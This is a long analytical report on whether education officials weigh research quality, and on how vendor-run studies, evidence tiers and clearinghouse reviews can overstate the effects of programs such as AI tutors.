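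Officials may ignore even a plain statement that a study was randomized. In *Understanding Education Policy Preferences*, Crawfurd, Hares and colleagues (2021) interviewed 931 officials in 35 low- and middle-income countries, most of them in education ministries or related agencies. Each official heard about one of three real studies of scripted lessons, which give teachers detailed guides. One study took place in 50 schools in South Africa, one in 170 in the United States and one in 800 in Kenya. All three were randomized trials, but the interviewers told only a randomly chosen group of officials this. The officials guessed the size of the effect on a five-step scale, learned the true result and then predicted the effect in their own country.

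Fifteen percent of officials moved toward the study's result, 64 percent did not move, and 22 percent moved away. Officials who knew that the study was randomized were no more likely to move toward its result. The estimated difference was slightly negative, and the researchers could rule out an increase of more than about two percentage points. Each additional 100 schools in a study raised the chance that officials would move toward its result by about two points, and coming from a developing country raised it by about five.

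The low rate of learning understates how much the officials learned. Almost a third had already guessed the result correctly, so their guesses could not improve, and an official can believe a Kenyan result and still expect a different one in their own country. The apparent preference for large studies is uncertain because the Kenyan study was both the largest and the one with the biggest effects. Neither problem affects the comparison between officials who knew about the randomization and those who did not.

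Officials also seem to respond more to good news than to bad. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) found that participants in their experiments changed their beliefs more after favorable results and paid little attention to confidence intervals, the ranges that indicate how uncertain an estimate is. Vendors mostly present favorable results and seldom include confidence intervals in their brochures.

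Officials can still value research. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) let 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors, use tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States to buy the results of studies of early childhood programs. On average, the officials gave up tickets worth about $36 for one study's results. They gave up more tickets for large studies, but not for studies from countries with income levels closer to Brazil's. Every study was a randomized trial, so the experiment could not test whether the officials cared about study design.

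In a second experiment, the same team measured what mayors did. They invited about half of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on studies of letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Of the municipalities whose mayors were not invited, 32 percent were using such letters 15 to 24 months later. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality used the letters by 10 percentage points.

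This is the best evidence that research can change what officials do, but the conditions were favorable. The mayors had the power to act and the letters were cheap, whereas the officials Nakajima studied were only advising their agencies on a divisive subject. The researchers had also found and judged the studies for the mayors. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a bare recommendation might have worked just as well, and a label is similar to a bare recommendation.

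The source of a recommendation may also matter. *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, by García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues, reports a nationwide trial in which local policymakers heard about the same inexpensive, non-ideological policy from think tanks and newspapers of opposing views, or from a research institution with no obvious ideology. Adoption was 65 percent higher when the sender shared the policymakers' ideology. If the same holds for ratings, officials may disregard those from a certifier they distrust, however good its methods are.

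### Sending evidence to schools

Many efforts to help schools use research consist of publishing a good summary and hoping that teachers read it. Two large trials in England, known together as the Literacy Octopus because of their many arms, tested whether this does pupils any good. In the larger trial, Lord, Rabiasz and colleagues (2017), in *‘Literacy Octopus’ Dissemination Trial*, randomly divided 12,500 primary schools, more than 80 percent of those in the country, into five groups of 2,500. One group received nothing. The others received one of these:

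- a printed guide to teaching reading
- a magazine and email summaries of research, with access to a searchable database of evidence-based programs
- a link to recorded talks and materials from a research conference
- a subscription to a website with step-by-step guides to teaching techniques

Schools started to receive the materials in early 2015. In the national English tests of summer 2016, which pupils take at the end of primary school, each of the four groups scored 0.01 standard deviations above the group that received nothing. The confidence intervals ran from −0.01 to 0.03, and an effect of 0.03 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. Lord and colleagues checked again with the next year's pupils, in case schools needed time to change their teaching, and found effects of about zero.

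The second trial added some support, such as invitations to after-school seminars on using the materials. Sharples reports in *Untangling the ‘Literacy Octopus’* that it raised neither attainment nor teachers' likelihood of using research. He worked for the Education Endowment Foundation, the charity that helped fund both trials, so he had little reason to play down their success. He concluded that even the supported schools had received too little help to put the research into practice.

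The researchers in the larger trial didn't record who read the materials. In the smaller one, just under three fifths of the schools that were only sent materials made at least some use of them. If one school in ten used them in the larger trial, a gain of 0.30 in those schools and none elsewhere would produce an average effect of 0.03. The trial is therefore much better evidence about whether mailing research to schools helps than about whether using it does. The materials also dealt mainly with teaching, not purchasing. The group with the searchable database was most like an American district with access to a clearinghouse, and its pupils did no better than the rest.

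### Would officials heed a label?

These experiments support the conclusion that officials need tier labels because they do not weigh a study's design. They also support the opposite conclusion, that officials will ignore the labels for the same reason they ignore the design.

The officials in Nakajima's experiment who reasoned better about science were more likely to choose the lottery study, which suggests that the others were held back more by a lack of understanding than by unwillingness. Cheng, Thompson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 323 civil servants in three states for *Evidence-based Practices and U.S. State Government Civil Servants*, and 54 percent said that evidence-based practices were useful in decisions on budgets, policy and contracts. But time constraints were among the main obstacles to using them, so a rating that takes two seconds to read would suit these officials.

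Crawfurd's result points the other way, since officials who were told that a study was randomized did not trust it more. But "randomized" is a technical term, and only someone who already knows why randomization matters would recognize it as a sign of quality. ESSA's "strong evidence" is a judgment of quality in plain English, so officials could easily respond to it even if they ignore "randomized".

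*Evaluating use of evidence in U.S. state governments* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a conjoint experiment in which civil servants in three states chose between programs backed by different evidence. A rating of "evidence-based", which the experiment also tested, shifted their preferences toward evidence with higher internal validity. The civil servants also preferred recent evidence from their own states and evaluations by independent government or university teams.

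Four members of the team, including Carter and Cheng, wrote in *Do you want government to support your policy idea?* that state decision makers were 22 percent more likely to support a program if it had both rigorous research and an "evidence based" label. The figure combines the two, so it does not show how much the label would increase support for a program with poor research.

Under ESSA, the single label "evidence-based" usually covers all four tiers. If the phrase itself sways officials, the vendor of a Tier 4 product that has never raised a score can use it as freely as the vendor of a Tier 1 product. The result would then be encouraging for clearinghouse ratings that require strong evidence, but worrying for the lowest tier.

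Even officials who respect the tiers will usually see an effect size beside them, and the largest one may come from a small, weak study. If they respond to effect sizes as strongly as Spohn's officials did, a rating of the study's design may have little effect on their choices. A clearinghouse could instead adjust each effect size for the quality of the study. Suppose that the effects of AI tutors vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.10. Under the learning formula, an estimate of 0.40 from a trial with 50 students in each group would shrink to 0.08, while an estimate of 0.10 from a trial with 5,000 in each group would stay at about 0.10. An official who chose the bigger number would then choose the better-supported product.

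There seems to be no published experiment in which officials saw the same product with different ESSA tiers. Bazzoli (2025) registered a similar experiment, *Policymaker Preferences for Study Characteristics in Evidence-Based Policy*, and planned to ask at least 1,000 Italian policymakers to choose between studies with a before-and-after, quasi-experimental or experimental design. The experiment names the designs without ranking them, so it could show whether the technical terms influence policymakers' choices, but not whether a grade such as an ESSA tier would.

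To test how tiers affect officials' choices of AI products, researchers would have to show officials an AI tutor with a randomly assigned effect size and a randomly assigned tier, or no tier. The most useful comparison would be between Tier 4 and no tier. If officials preferred the tutor with Tier 4, they would be treating a written rationale and an unfinished study as a reason to buy.

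## Developers' studies compared with independent ones

The value of an evidence tier depends on the studies behind it, and vendors run or pay for many of those studies. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues compared developers' studies with independent ones in a 2020 journal article, summarized in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*. When a developer had conducted or funded the study, the average effect was 1.7 times as large as in independent studies of the same program.

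### The same program, studied twice

Wolf and colleagues took their studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, so federal reviewers had already examined them. The Hechinger Report, an education news organization, described a 2019 draft of the work in *The dark side of education research*. The draft covered about 170 studies of reading and math programs, the oldest from 1984. The team counted a study as a developer's if the program's inventor, its distributor or an employee of either took part in the research, or if the developer had hired someone else to do it. They classified 73 studies as developers' and 96 as independent. The developers' studies showed effects about 70 percent larger on average.

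That gap could be innocent if companies that pay for research have better products, or if independent researchers prefer to test doubtful ones. Comparing studies of the same program rules out these explanations. In the draft, 18 programs had both developers' and independent studies, and the developers' studies showed gains about 80 percent larger. The ratio of 1.7 comes from the final analysis, which also adjusted for other features of the studies and programs.

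If independent researchers find that an AI tutor raises scores by 0.10 standard deviations, a ratio of 1.7 means that the developer's study will typically show 0.17. An effect of 0.10 would move the median student to the 54th percentile, and an effect of 0.17 would move that student only slightly higher, to the 57th. But the top three tiers all require statistical significance, which takes far fewer students to reach with the larger effect. In a simple trial that doesn't adjust for earlier scores, an effect of 0.10 becomes significant with about 800 students in each group, and an effect of 0.17 with about 280.

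Even when they evaluate the same program, developers' studies and independent ones can differ in more than who paid for them. The developer may have tested a different version, or sent its own trainers into schools that were eager to take part. Eighteen programs is also a small sample for estimating a ratio.

### Withheld results

Wolf and colleagues found some signs that developers "bury" disappointing results more often than independent researchers do. A government agency or foundation that pays for a study expects a report whatever the result, but a company can keep its report private. Wolf speculated to The Hechinger Report that developers call a failed trial a "pilot" and file it away.

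Withholding trials that found no significant gain could produce the whole gap between developers' and independent studies, even if every study is honest. Suppose the true effect of an AI tutor is 0.10 and its developer runs honest trials with 175 students in each group. If the company releases only the trials with significant gains, the average effect in those trials will be about 0.27.

The evidence that companies withhold results is indirect, because nobody outside a company can count the reports it never released. Some of it comes from the Education Endowment Foundation in England and the US Education Department's evaluation center, which commit to publishing every trial they fund. *External anchors reveal target-population effects hidden by published clinical-trial evidence* (2026) calculated an average of only 0.036 across 271 effect sizes from those trials. However, these funders tested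 different programs from the developers, so withheld results are only one possible reason why the developers' figures are higher.

The Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* collects several re-analyses on the same question. In one, Cheung and Slavin (2016) examined 645 studies of reading, math and science programs and found effects roughly twice as large in published articles as in unpublished documents. Journals may be partly responsible, because they prefer striking results too.

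Reviewers can also leave out disappointing results that researchers have reported. Straight Talk on Evidence (2018) criticized the WWC's review of New Chance, a program for young mothers who had left school. The program helped more of them earn a high-school equivalency certificate, but it did not help them find and keep jobs, and it had small negative effects on their emotional well-being. The WWC's reviewers did not mention the findings on employment or well-being.

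### Tests that suit the program

If an AI reading tutor teaches 200 words and the vendor then tests children on those words, the children who used the tutor will outscore a comparison group that never practiced them, whether or not their reading has improved.

Robert Slavin, a member of Wolf's team, explained in HuffPost why Evidence for ESSA, a clearinghouse at Johns Hopkins University, at the time rejected all tests made by a program's developers or by the researchers studying it. He cited Marta Pellegrini's analysis of the reading and math studies accepted by the WWC. The average effect was 0.52 on tests made by researchers or developers and 0.19 on independent tests. Slavin added that a test can be reliable and valid by the usual standards and still be unfair for evaluating a program, because those standards don't cover whether both groups had studied the material.

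Wolf and Harbatkin (2023), in *Making Sense of Effect Sizes*, examined the question more thoroughly. According to EdCentral, a website that summarizes education research, they used 373 studies from the WWC with 1,553 effect sizes and sorted the outcome measures into four types:

- independent and broad, such as a state reading test
- independent and narrow, such as a test of phonics alone
- made by the program's developer
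- made by the authors of the study

Wolf and Harbatkin found larger effects on measures made by developers or researchers than on independent ones. Differences in study quality, programs, students or how faithfully schools followed the program did not seem to explain this. They concluded that the two kinds of measure overlap only slightly in what they capture, and doubted that officials should rely on developers' and researchers' own tests when schools have to improve results on independent ones.

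Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, looked for the cause of the gap in students' answers to individual questions. A tutor that makes children better readers should improve their results about equally on every question of a reading test, while one that mostly teaches them particular words should improve their results a great deal on a few questions and hardly at all on the others.

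In 32 randomized trials, the average effect was 0.10 on independent tests and 0.14 higher on researchers' own tests. Gains on the researchers' tests were also less even. On one vocabulary test, the average effect was about 0.5 standard deviations, but the effect on the single word "settle" was more than 3, even though the program had reportedly not taught that word directly.

Allowing for unevenness reduced Gilbert and Soland's gap only slightly, from 0.14 to 0.12. In the 2024 version of their paper, which used slightly fewer trials, allowing for unevenness and one other feature of the questions reduced the gap from 0.24 to 0.15. In *Statistical Methods and Sensitivity Analyses*, Halpin used a different method and attributed 68 percent of the gap to gains on particular questions. These estimates differ too much to establish the cause. Most of Gilbert and Soland's trials also used only one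 kind of test, so their gap partly reflects differences between programs. They report that Wolf and Harbatkin found a gap of between 0.24 and 0.32 when comparing tests within the same study.

There is less data on tutoring software. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025) reports an average effect of 0.48 on researchers' own tests, but the confidence interval runs from −0.15 to 1.12.

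A developer can reasonably object that independent tests are too broad to detect what a tutor taught. If the 200 words hardly appear on the state test, a child can learn all of them without scoring any higher. The vendor's own test may then be the only one that detects the tutor's effect, and an official who wants children to learn those words should look at it. But the vendor can mislead officials by describing the result as a gain in "reading", since an effect size of 0.40 looks the same whichever test produced it. Rossiter, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes*, argue that evaluations should report raw effects. An official told that children had learned 30 more of the 200 words would at least know what the vendor had measured.

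### Counting only the students who used it

In Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem*, Laurence Holt (2024) looked at studies of four popular online math programs. Among students who used the programs as recommended, the effects were 0.26 for Khan Academy, 0.22 for i-Ready, 0.20 for DreamBox and 0.14 for IXL. Khan Academy's own researchers carried out its study, which covered 99 districts. They found that 4.7 percent of students used the program for the recommended 30 minutes or more a week. Horn (2024), in *The solution for the ‘other 95 percent’ to learn math*, put the share at roughly 5 percent in all four studies, but Holt gave an exact figure only for Khan Academy and called the others "similarly low".

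A district pays for all its students. If Khan Academy had raised scores by 0.26 for those 4.7 percent and not at all for the rest, the average gain across all students would have been about 0.01.

Selection bias could also account for much of the 0.26. Suppose a program teaches nothing and its usage follows a bell curve. If keen students use it more, so that each standard deviation of extra use goes with scores 0.125 standard deviations higher, the top 4.7 percent of users will score on average 0.26 standard deviations above the average student. A link that weak could easily remain after adjusting for last year's scores.

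Holt did not think vendors were necessarily to blame for the low usage, any more than a drug company is to blame when patients don't take their pills. He cited a Harvard study of DreamBox in which usage depended more on teachers and schools than on students' preferences. He also quoted Ken Koedinger, an education technology researcher, who said there was solid evidence that practice improves learning. So the programs may well help students who use them properly. But the claim is flawed because it describes a small, unusual group. Holt found that the size of this group was usually given in a footnote, if at all.

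Researchers can make the same mistake in a randomized trial. At a 2019 conference, reading specialist Timothy Shanahan described a study that excluded struggling students from the treatment group if they did not finish the program, but kept struggling students and their low scores in the comparison group. Wolf also found a developer's study that removed some students from the treatment group after random assignment.

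Excluding a small share of students can change a study's result. If an AI tutor has no effect but its developer excludes the tenth of the treatment group who would have scored lowest, the remaining students will finish about 0.2 standard deviations ahead of the comparison group. Adjusting for earlier scores would remove part of this false gain, but probably not all of it.

### Small, short and selective studies

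Cheung and Slavin found that effects were roughly twice as large in small trials as in large ones, and in published articles as in unpublished studies. Neitzel and colleagues (2018) also found larger effects in small trials among the WWC's reading and math studies, after controlling for design, type of program and type of test. Part of the reason may be that researchers can give a handful of classrooms more help than they could ever give a whole district. Neitzel and colleagues concluded that this, publication bias and the other explanations they considered did not together account for the full effect of sample size.

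In an analysis of 185 math studies, Slavin and Smith (2009) found that effects differed much more between small and large experiments than between randomized and matched ones. This is a problem for ESSA's tiers, because the statute ranks studies by design and sets no minimum size.

Short studies may plausibly make a product look more effective, though this is less well documented. A new app may hold children's attention for six weeks but bore them by the tenth, and a test on the last day doesn't show how much they will remember later. The statute sets no minimum study length. Evidence for ESSA (2023) required at least 12 weeks, and Evidence for ESSA's *Standards and Procedures* (2026) lowered the minimum to 10, or 8 for science.

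The 2026 standards also make it easier for a program to earn a tier based on results from only some of the students. Previously, a program needed a significant result across a band of grades, such as grades 3 to 6. Now a significant result in a single grade, state or district can be enough, as can one among the students who were furthest behind at the start. The clearinghouse gives the example of a study in Kansas and Iowa with no significant effect overall. If the Kansas results meet the requirements for Moderate evidence and the Iowa results are not significant in either direction, the program is rated Moderate.

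Ratings based on a single subgroup have some safeguards. The subgroup has to meet the size rule by itself, a significant negative result elsewhere can cancel the rating, and the published effect size is an average over all the sites. Even so, an ineffective program with separate results for six grades has about a 14 percent chance of at least one false success, compared with 2.5 percent for a single overall result. Nobody knows how often developers look for a favorable subgroup, because there is no record of the analyses they discard.

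### Gaming, enthusiasm and fit

These results don't prove that vendors meant to deceive anyone. Wolf told The Hechinger Report that some cases were probably fraud but that not all were. Wolf said developers believe in their products and want a study that shows those products at their best. When Wolf asked researchers at a presentation whether the results surprised them, every one said no.

Developers' studies can show larger effects than independent ones for different reasons. A company that drops its weakest students to save a failing trial is gaming the tiers. A founder who writes a test of what every second-grader ought to know may be sincere, even though only the children who used the founder's AI tutor have studied the material. A company that tries its tutor in schools with working headsets and an enthusiastic principal may get a result that is accurate for schools like those. All three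 look the same in a re-analysis, which is why Wolf and colleagues said that the evidence on the cause was unclear.

The reason developers' studies report larger effects matters to a buyer. If the developer's trial took place where the tutor fits best, a district with similar schools can expect a similar gain, but no district can expect it if the company withheld four failed trials. An official who doesn't know which happened could divide the developer's effect size by 1.7, which would probably be better than taking it at face value. But that ratio is an average for reading and math programs that all predate today's AI tutors, and no one has calculated one for AI tutors.

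### What the clearinghouses adopted

Wolf and colleagues recommended preregistration, in which researchers publish their design and outcome measures before the study begins. The Society for Research on Educational Effectiveness had opened a registry for this in 2018. Preregistration makes it harder to switch outcomes or leave a failed trial unreported. But a developer can still preregister a test that favors the program, and researchers often have to change a study when something goes wrong in a school. Wolf also argued that studies should disclose who paid for them, because the team often had to contact researchers to find out.

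The two clearinghouses have done more to address tests and samples than sponsorship. The table compares the What Works Clearinghouse's March 2023 protocol with Evidence for ESSA's 2026 standards.

| Remedy | WWC | Evidence for ESSA |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests | In literacy and math, only independent tests can decide a program's tier | Accepts developers' and researchers' own tests if the study justifies them |
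| Counting light users | Results for everyone assigned to the program normally decide the tier | Rejects samples restricted by usage |
| No credit for subgroups | Subgroup results are supplementary and cannot decide the tier | One grade, one site or the lowest-scoring students can earn a tier |
| Preregistration | Not required by the protocol | No general requirement |
| Disclosure of funding | Not required by the protocol | No general requirement |

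The WWC's rule on tests depends on who made the program as well as who made the test. For example, i-Ready's test counts as independent in a study of another company's tutor but not in a study of i-Ready's own lessons. The rule protects buyers only where a tier depends on a WWC review. A vendor that claims a tier under the statute alone can still use its own test, and the Education Department's August 2026 proposal would also remove the WWC from the definitions for competitive grants.

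Evidence for ESSA moved in the opposite direction. In 2023 it still rejected all tests made by researchers or developers. It now accepts one if the study gives evidence that the test is reliable and valid, shows that it is unlikely to favor the program, and explains why an independent test would not do. Reliability and validity would not have satisfied Slavin, who died in 2021. The second condition addresses his objection, but reviewers will have to rely on the study's own account to judge whether the test favors the program.

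The clearinghouse requires independence in some cases. A third party must carry out any study that relies only on public data for whole schools or districts, and any survey of teachers' satisfaction that appears on a program's page. An external reviewer must rate studies by Johns Hopkins employees. No similar rule covers ordinary trials, so a vendor's own staff can run the randomized trial that earns its tutor a Strong rating.

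## How the clearinghouses fared

Clearinghouses differ in the tests they accept and in other ways, so one program can earn several different ratings. An official who relies on a rating needs other reviewers to agree with it, later trials to confirm it, and the clearinghouse to publish it before the district signs a contract.

### Different verdicts on the same program

Mansi Wadhwa, Jingwen Zheng and Thomas Cook compared ten clearinghouses' reviews of nearly 1,360 education programs. Sparks (2024) reports in *What Does 'Evidence-Based' Mean?* that 83 percent had a rating from only one clearinghouse, so nobody knows whether a second would have agreed. Of the other 230 or so, fewer than one in three had consistent ratings.

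Of the programs on which at least two clearinghouses gave matching verdicts, more than 80 percent had failed both times. Chance alone could produce so high a share. If two clearinghouses each recommended one program in five at random, they would both reject 64 percent of programs and both recommend 4 percent, so 94 percent of their agreements would be rejections. Buyers mostly want agreement about what works. If the 80 percent figure also holds for the programs with consistent ratings, reviewers agreed that a program worked in at most about 15 of 1,360 cases.

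Five clearinghouses reviewed Peer-Assisted Learning Strategies, in which students tutor each other in reading and math. One recommended the program as a whole, and another called it promising. Two others judged reading and math separately. One recommended the math program, and the other did not find the program promising in either subject. The last recommended it for some outcomes but not others.

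Some of the apparent disagreement arises because some verdicts cover a whole program and others cover a single outcome. But two clearinghouses looked specifically at the math program and reached opposite conclusions.

Much of the conflict among clearinghouses comes from their rules, which differ on which outcomes count, how many students a study needs, how long it must last and whether it must be a randomized trial. They usually want researchers to follow up a year after the program, but some accept less. For example, a significant gain in a single grade can earn a program a tier from Evidence for ESSA but not from the WWC.

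Some of the differences reflect what the reviewers value. Bill Daggett, who founded one of the ten clearinghouses, told Sparks that written tests cannot measure skills such as critical thinking and collaboration. His organization doesn't try to match the others' definition of good evidence. He conceded that scoring such skills with a rubric is always somewhat subjective.

Even two ratings from the same clearinghouse may not mean the same thing, because its standards can change. The What Works Clearinghouse published six versions of its standards between 2008 and 2020 and has since moved to a seventh.

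Disagreement among clearinghouses helps vendors more than buyers. A vendor can quote the most favorable of several ratings, just as it can cite the best of several studies, and an official who sees "recommended" on a brochure won't know that another clearinghouse rejected the product. Wadhwa and colleagues concluded that the term "evidence-based" is of limited use while clearinghouses disagree about what evidence is acceptable.

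### Ratings that rest on one study

Jean Stockard of the University of Oregon found that half of the WWC's intervention reports relied on a single study. Those studies had met the WWC's research standards, but nobody had repeated them to check the results.

Researchers have little reason to repeat earlier studies. IES's *Reimagining the Institute of Education Sciences* (2026), a plan for the Education Department's research arm, which runs the WWC, points out that researchers typically want to study something new. The WWC depends on studies accumulating, but running a second trial of someone else's reading program is unlikely to do much for a researcher's career.

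Reviewers could get more studies by accepting weaker designs. Stockard looked at more than 120 studies of Reading Mastery, a widely used literacy program, and found that reviews were more consistent and precise when they also counted studies other than randomized trials. However, if the extra studies all share a bias, they can make a review's estimate more precise but still wrong.

Another answer is that not every product needs its own trial. Julie Brosnan of the National Student Support Accelerator, which collects research on tutoring, told Sparks that running a randomized trial of every tutoring program would not be feasible or cost-effective, since the evidence for tutoring is already strong. Brosnan suggested that school leaders check whether a program shares the features of programs with good evidence, and then collect their own data. This approach works less well for an AI tutor, because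 much of the evidence is about human tutors.

### An early success overturned

Project CRISS, which trains teachers to improve literacy in grades 3 to 12, did get a second trial. Straight Talk on Evidence used the case to criticize how the What Works Clearinghouse (WWC) combined studies.

| | First trial (reported in 1994) | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 231 students in 12 classrooms | 2,338 students in 38 schools |
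| Reading test | Designed by the research team | Independent and standardized |
| Length | 18 weeks | One school year |
| Effect | 1.1 standard deviations | Not significant, and slightly below zero |

An effect of 1.1 would move the average student from the 50th percentile to the 86th. In the second trial, the developer trained the teachers and supported them through the year, so poor training is not an obvious explanation for the result. The researchers continued for another year and again found no significant effect.

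The WWC's reviewers accepted both trials and took a simple average of their effects, which gave 12 classrooms the same weight as 38 schools. They reported "potentially positive effects" and a gain from the 50th percentile to the 70th. If they had weighted the trials by the number of students and counted the second effect as zero, the average would have been about 0.10, or the 54th percentile. The program's website cited the WWC's report as evidence that CRISS was "research-validated".

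The WWC has since dealt with much of this criticism. According to *What Works Clearinghouse*, a project page of the American Institutes for Research, the 2020 handbooks introduced meta-analytic techniques for combining studies, which usually give more weight to larger ones. Under the 2023 protocol, results on a test designed by the research team could not determine a literacy program's tier.

Better averaging does not help if reviewers never revisit a program. The WWC's positive report on another program, Lessons in Character, relied on two preliminary studies. Several years later, a large federal trial found no significant effect, but the report did not include that trial.

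The first CRISS result may have been a mistake, or the program may have worked in six classrooms that its developer could watch closely but not in ordinary schools. A district about to buy the program would make the same decision either way.

### How much programs achieve in large trials

CRISS is not unusual. In *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative*, Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019) analyzed 141 of the randomized trials funded by the Education Endowment Foundation and the US Education Department's evaluation center, involving 1.2 million students. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. John Hattie had estimated the average effect in education research at 0.40 in his well-known synthesis of more than 800 meta-analyses.

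The estimates were also very uncertain. The confidence intervals were 0.30 wide on average, so a program with an estimated effect of 0.06 might have a true effect anywhere from −0.09 to 0.21. An official reading that result could not tell whether the program was harmful, useless or one of the best on the market.

The trials were imprecise for their size. The median trial had 2,386 students, and randomly assigning that many students individually would give an interval about 0.16 wide. The actual median width was 0.24, probably because many of the trials assigned whole schools or classes. Children in the same school tend to resemble each other, so each extra child adds less information.

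Lortie-Forgues and Inglis also calculated a Bayes factor for each trial, which is the likelihood of its result if the program worked divided by the likelihood if it did nothing. They called a trial uninformative if this ratio was between one-third and three. By this test, 40 percent of the trials were uninformative, 38 percent favored no effect and 23 percent favored a benefit. They assumed that working programs would have an average effect of about 0.16, so some programs in the 38 percent may have had a small benefit.

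Some of the programs surely worked. If none had, chance would have produced about four significant positive results in 141 trials, and there were about 32. But a program with a true effect of 0.06 had a 23 percent chance of a significant result in the average trial. A clearinghouse that requires significance will miss about three quarters of such programs. It will also exaggerate the effects of the rest, because an estimate from a typical trial has to reach about 0.12 to be significant.

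This makes failed replications hard to interpret. If a tutor with a true effect of 0.06 gets a significant result in its first trial by chance, a second trial of the same size will usually find no significant effect, even though the tutor helps a little. A buyer can draw a firmer conclusion from the CRISS replication, because an estimate slightly below zero in 38 schools is very hard to reconcile with an effect of 1.1.

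### Should trials rank products at all?

A group that includes Lortie-Forgues and Inglis has since argued that researchers should mostly stop using randomized trials to rank programs. In *Experimental education research*, Sims, Anders and colleagues looked at 119 Education Endowment Foundation trials published up to 2025 and found no appreciable improvement in precision. They calculated that the intervals are too wide to confidently distinguish the median program from others between the 10th and 70th percentiles. The schools in a trial are also usually volunteers, and may differ from the schools that buy the program later.

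They would rather use trials to test theories, such as the idea that immediate correction helps children learn to read. Such a trial needs to show only whether the effect goes in the predicted direction, not how large it would be in a typical school. It therefore doesn't need a representative sample and can use a narrow test that closely matches the theory.

Such experiments can be much cheaper. One set, on whether students understand mathematical proofs better after learning to explain each step to themselves, cost its funder about £27,000, while the average Education Endowment Foundation trial costs around £500,000. Sims and colleagues also describe Helping Handwriting Shine, an eight-week program based on the theory that children who write more automatically can give more attention to content. Two large trials found no significant improvement in the children's writing and no improvement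 in their writing speed. A small experiment on speed alone could have shown that the program didn't make children write faster before anyone paid for the large trials.

Better tests of theories would make the rationale behind a Tier 4 product more trustworthy. But narrow tests tend to produce larger effects, so buyers should not use the results to compare products.

Sims and colleagues often prefer quasi-experiments for decisions about buying widely used programs, since these studies can draw on school records for far more students. Weidmann and Miratrix compared results from matched schools with results from randomized trials for 14 English primary school programs and found a typical selection bias of only 0.03. A buyer who accepted this argument would sometimes trust Tier 2 evidence over Tier 1.

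That goes too far for most AI products. A bias of 0.03 is half the average effect in the large trials, and the reassuring comparisons concern bias from differences between schools that adopt a program and schools that don't. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that bias from differences between students who use the program and students who don't is considerably harder to remove. The method also needs a program that many schools already use and good data on students from before and after they adopted it, and a district choosing among new AI tutors has neither.

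The main objection to giving up on rankings is that the district has to choose anyway. If two AI tutors both correct children's mistakes immediately, a trial of whether immediate correction works supports them equally, so an official needs some comparison of the two, even an imprecise one. Suppose separate trials put their effects at 0.10 and 0.05, each with an interval 0.24 wide. If the trials are otherwise comparable, there is about a 70 percent chance that the first tutor is better. That is more useful than choosing at random, but not enough to justify a much higher price.

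*What Works Clearinghouse* (Sparks, 2024) quotes Sara Schapiro, who directs the Alliance for Learning Innovation, a coalition that promotes education research. She sympathized with superintendents who have to work out, for each product, what evidence the vendor used and whether a third party produced it. She thought they needed more federal help to "sort through the noise".

The EEF, England's main funder of trials, has begun to consider the parts of programs as well as whole programs. Its *Changing how we think about 'what works'* introduces a list of 78 components of teaching that appear in different programs. A teacher who comments on students' writing as they work and a computer tutor that responds to each math answer both count as giving feedback during a task. Grouping them together does not show that feedback works equally well from either source. If researchers could show that, officials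 could judge a new AI tutor largely by its components.

### The What Works Clearinghouse up to 2024

After the WWC began in 2002, Sparks reports, many people complained that it was too slow to publish findings that educators could use. Grover Whitehurst, the first director of the Institute of Education Sciences (IES), admitted to Education Week in 2007 that the WWC was "a little too wonky at the moment". The specifications for its next contract called for some quick projects, a wider range of acceptable research designs and practical guides for educators.

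The WWC became more prominent after ESSA passed, because districts could now choose any school-improvement approach supported by evidence. It also inspired other clearinghouses, which made evidence easier to find but added to the confusion over what "evidence-based" meant. John Easton, another former IES director, worried that ratings of individual programs could mislead school leaders into expecting one purchase to improve a whole school.

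Its reviews remained slow. According to IES, the most comprehensive ones can take up to three years, and researchers need time to run the trials first. A vendor could easily replace the language model inside an AI tutor several times while officials waited for the review of the original version.

IES knew about the problem, and in 2024 its acting director, Matthew Soldner, planned regular, rapid scans of research to update the practice guides and find gaps in the evidence on subjects such as AI tools. The Federation of American Scientists' *Getting 'What Works' in Education into the Hands of Teachers and Students* promoted "living" reviews, which reviewers would update as new studies appeared.

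### The cuts and the plan for a smaller role

In February 2025 the Trump administration canceled many of IES's contracts. The government did not publish a detailed list, but people familiar with the programs said the cuts included the WWC, according to Education Week's *Educators Reeling as Trump Takes ‘Sledgehammer’ to Education Department Contracts* (2025). One of the WWC's contracts, worth $23.3 million, had been running for less than four weeks. IES's *What Works Clearinghouse Supporting and Analyzing Grantee Evaluations* describes it as technical help for the outside evaluators of projects with federal grants.

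IES then lost most of its staff. GAO's *Institute of Education Sciences*, published on December 1, 2026, counted 108 terminated contracts and found that 170 of the 192 people at IES had left by January 2026. The Department had ended the contracts without consulting IES's acting director. IES later reinstated some of the contracts and rehired at least seven of the people it had laid off.

Some researchers struggled to defend the agency's record. Tyler and Drew recall in *The most important lesson from 20 years of federally funded educational RCTs* that a research society urgently asked some of its members for examples of federally funded studies that had made a real difference to schools, and that there were hardly any. Other experts were more worried about buyers, warning in an article from the education news site The 74, republished by the television station KVIA, that weakening the WWC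 could leave district leaders unequipped to judge the products on sale.

The administration also commissioned Amber Northern to write the plan that IES published in February 2026. Northern consulted nearly 400 people, who repeatedly described the practice guides as the WWC's most useful work. The plan recommends that the WWC concentrate on these guides and related tools, and stop reviewing individual studies and programs ad hoc. Once there was enough evidence on a topic, IES would use AI to summarize it, and then decide which studies to review by the WWC's standards and whether to write a guide. Education Next's *Imagine There's No Politics* describes this as a shift from judging which programs are "evidence-based" to producing guides to good practice.

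There is a good case for this plan. A guide can combine many studies of one teaching method, so its advice doesn't depend on a single study, and the method won't change every time a vendor updates its software. But a district can't use a guide to decide which of three AI phonics tutors to buy.

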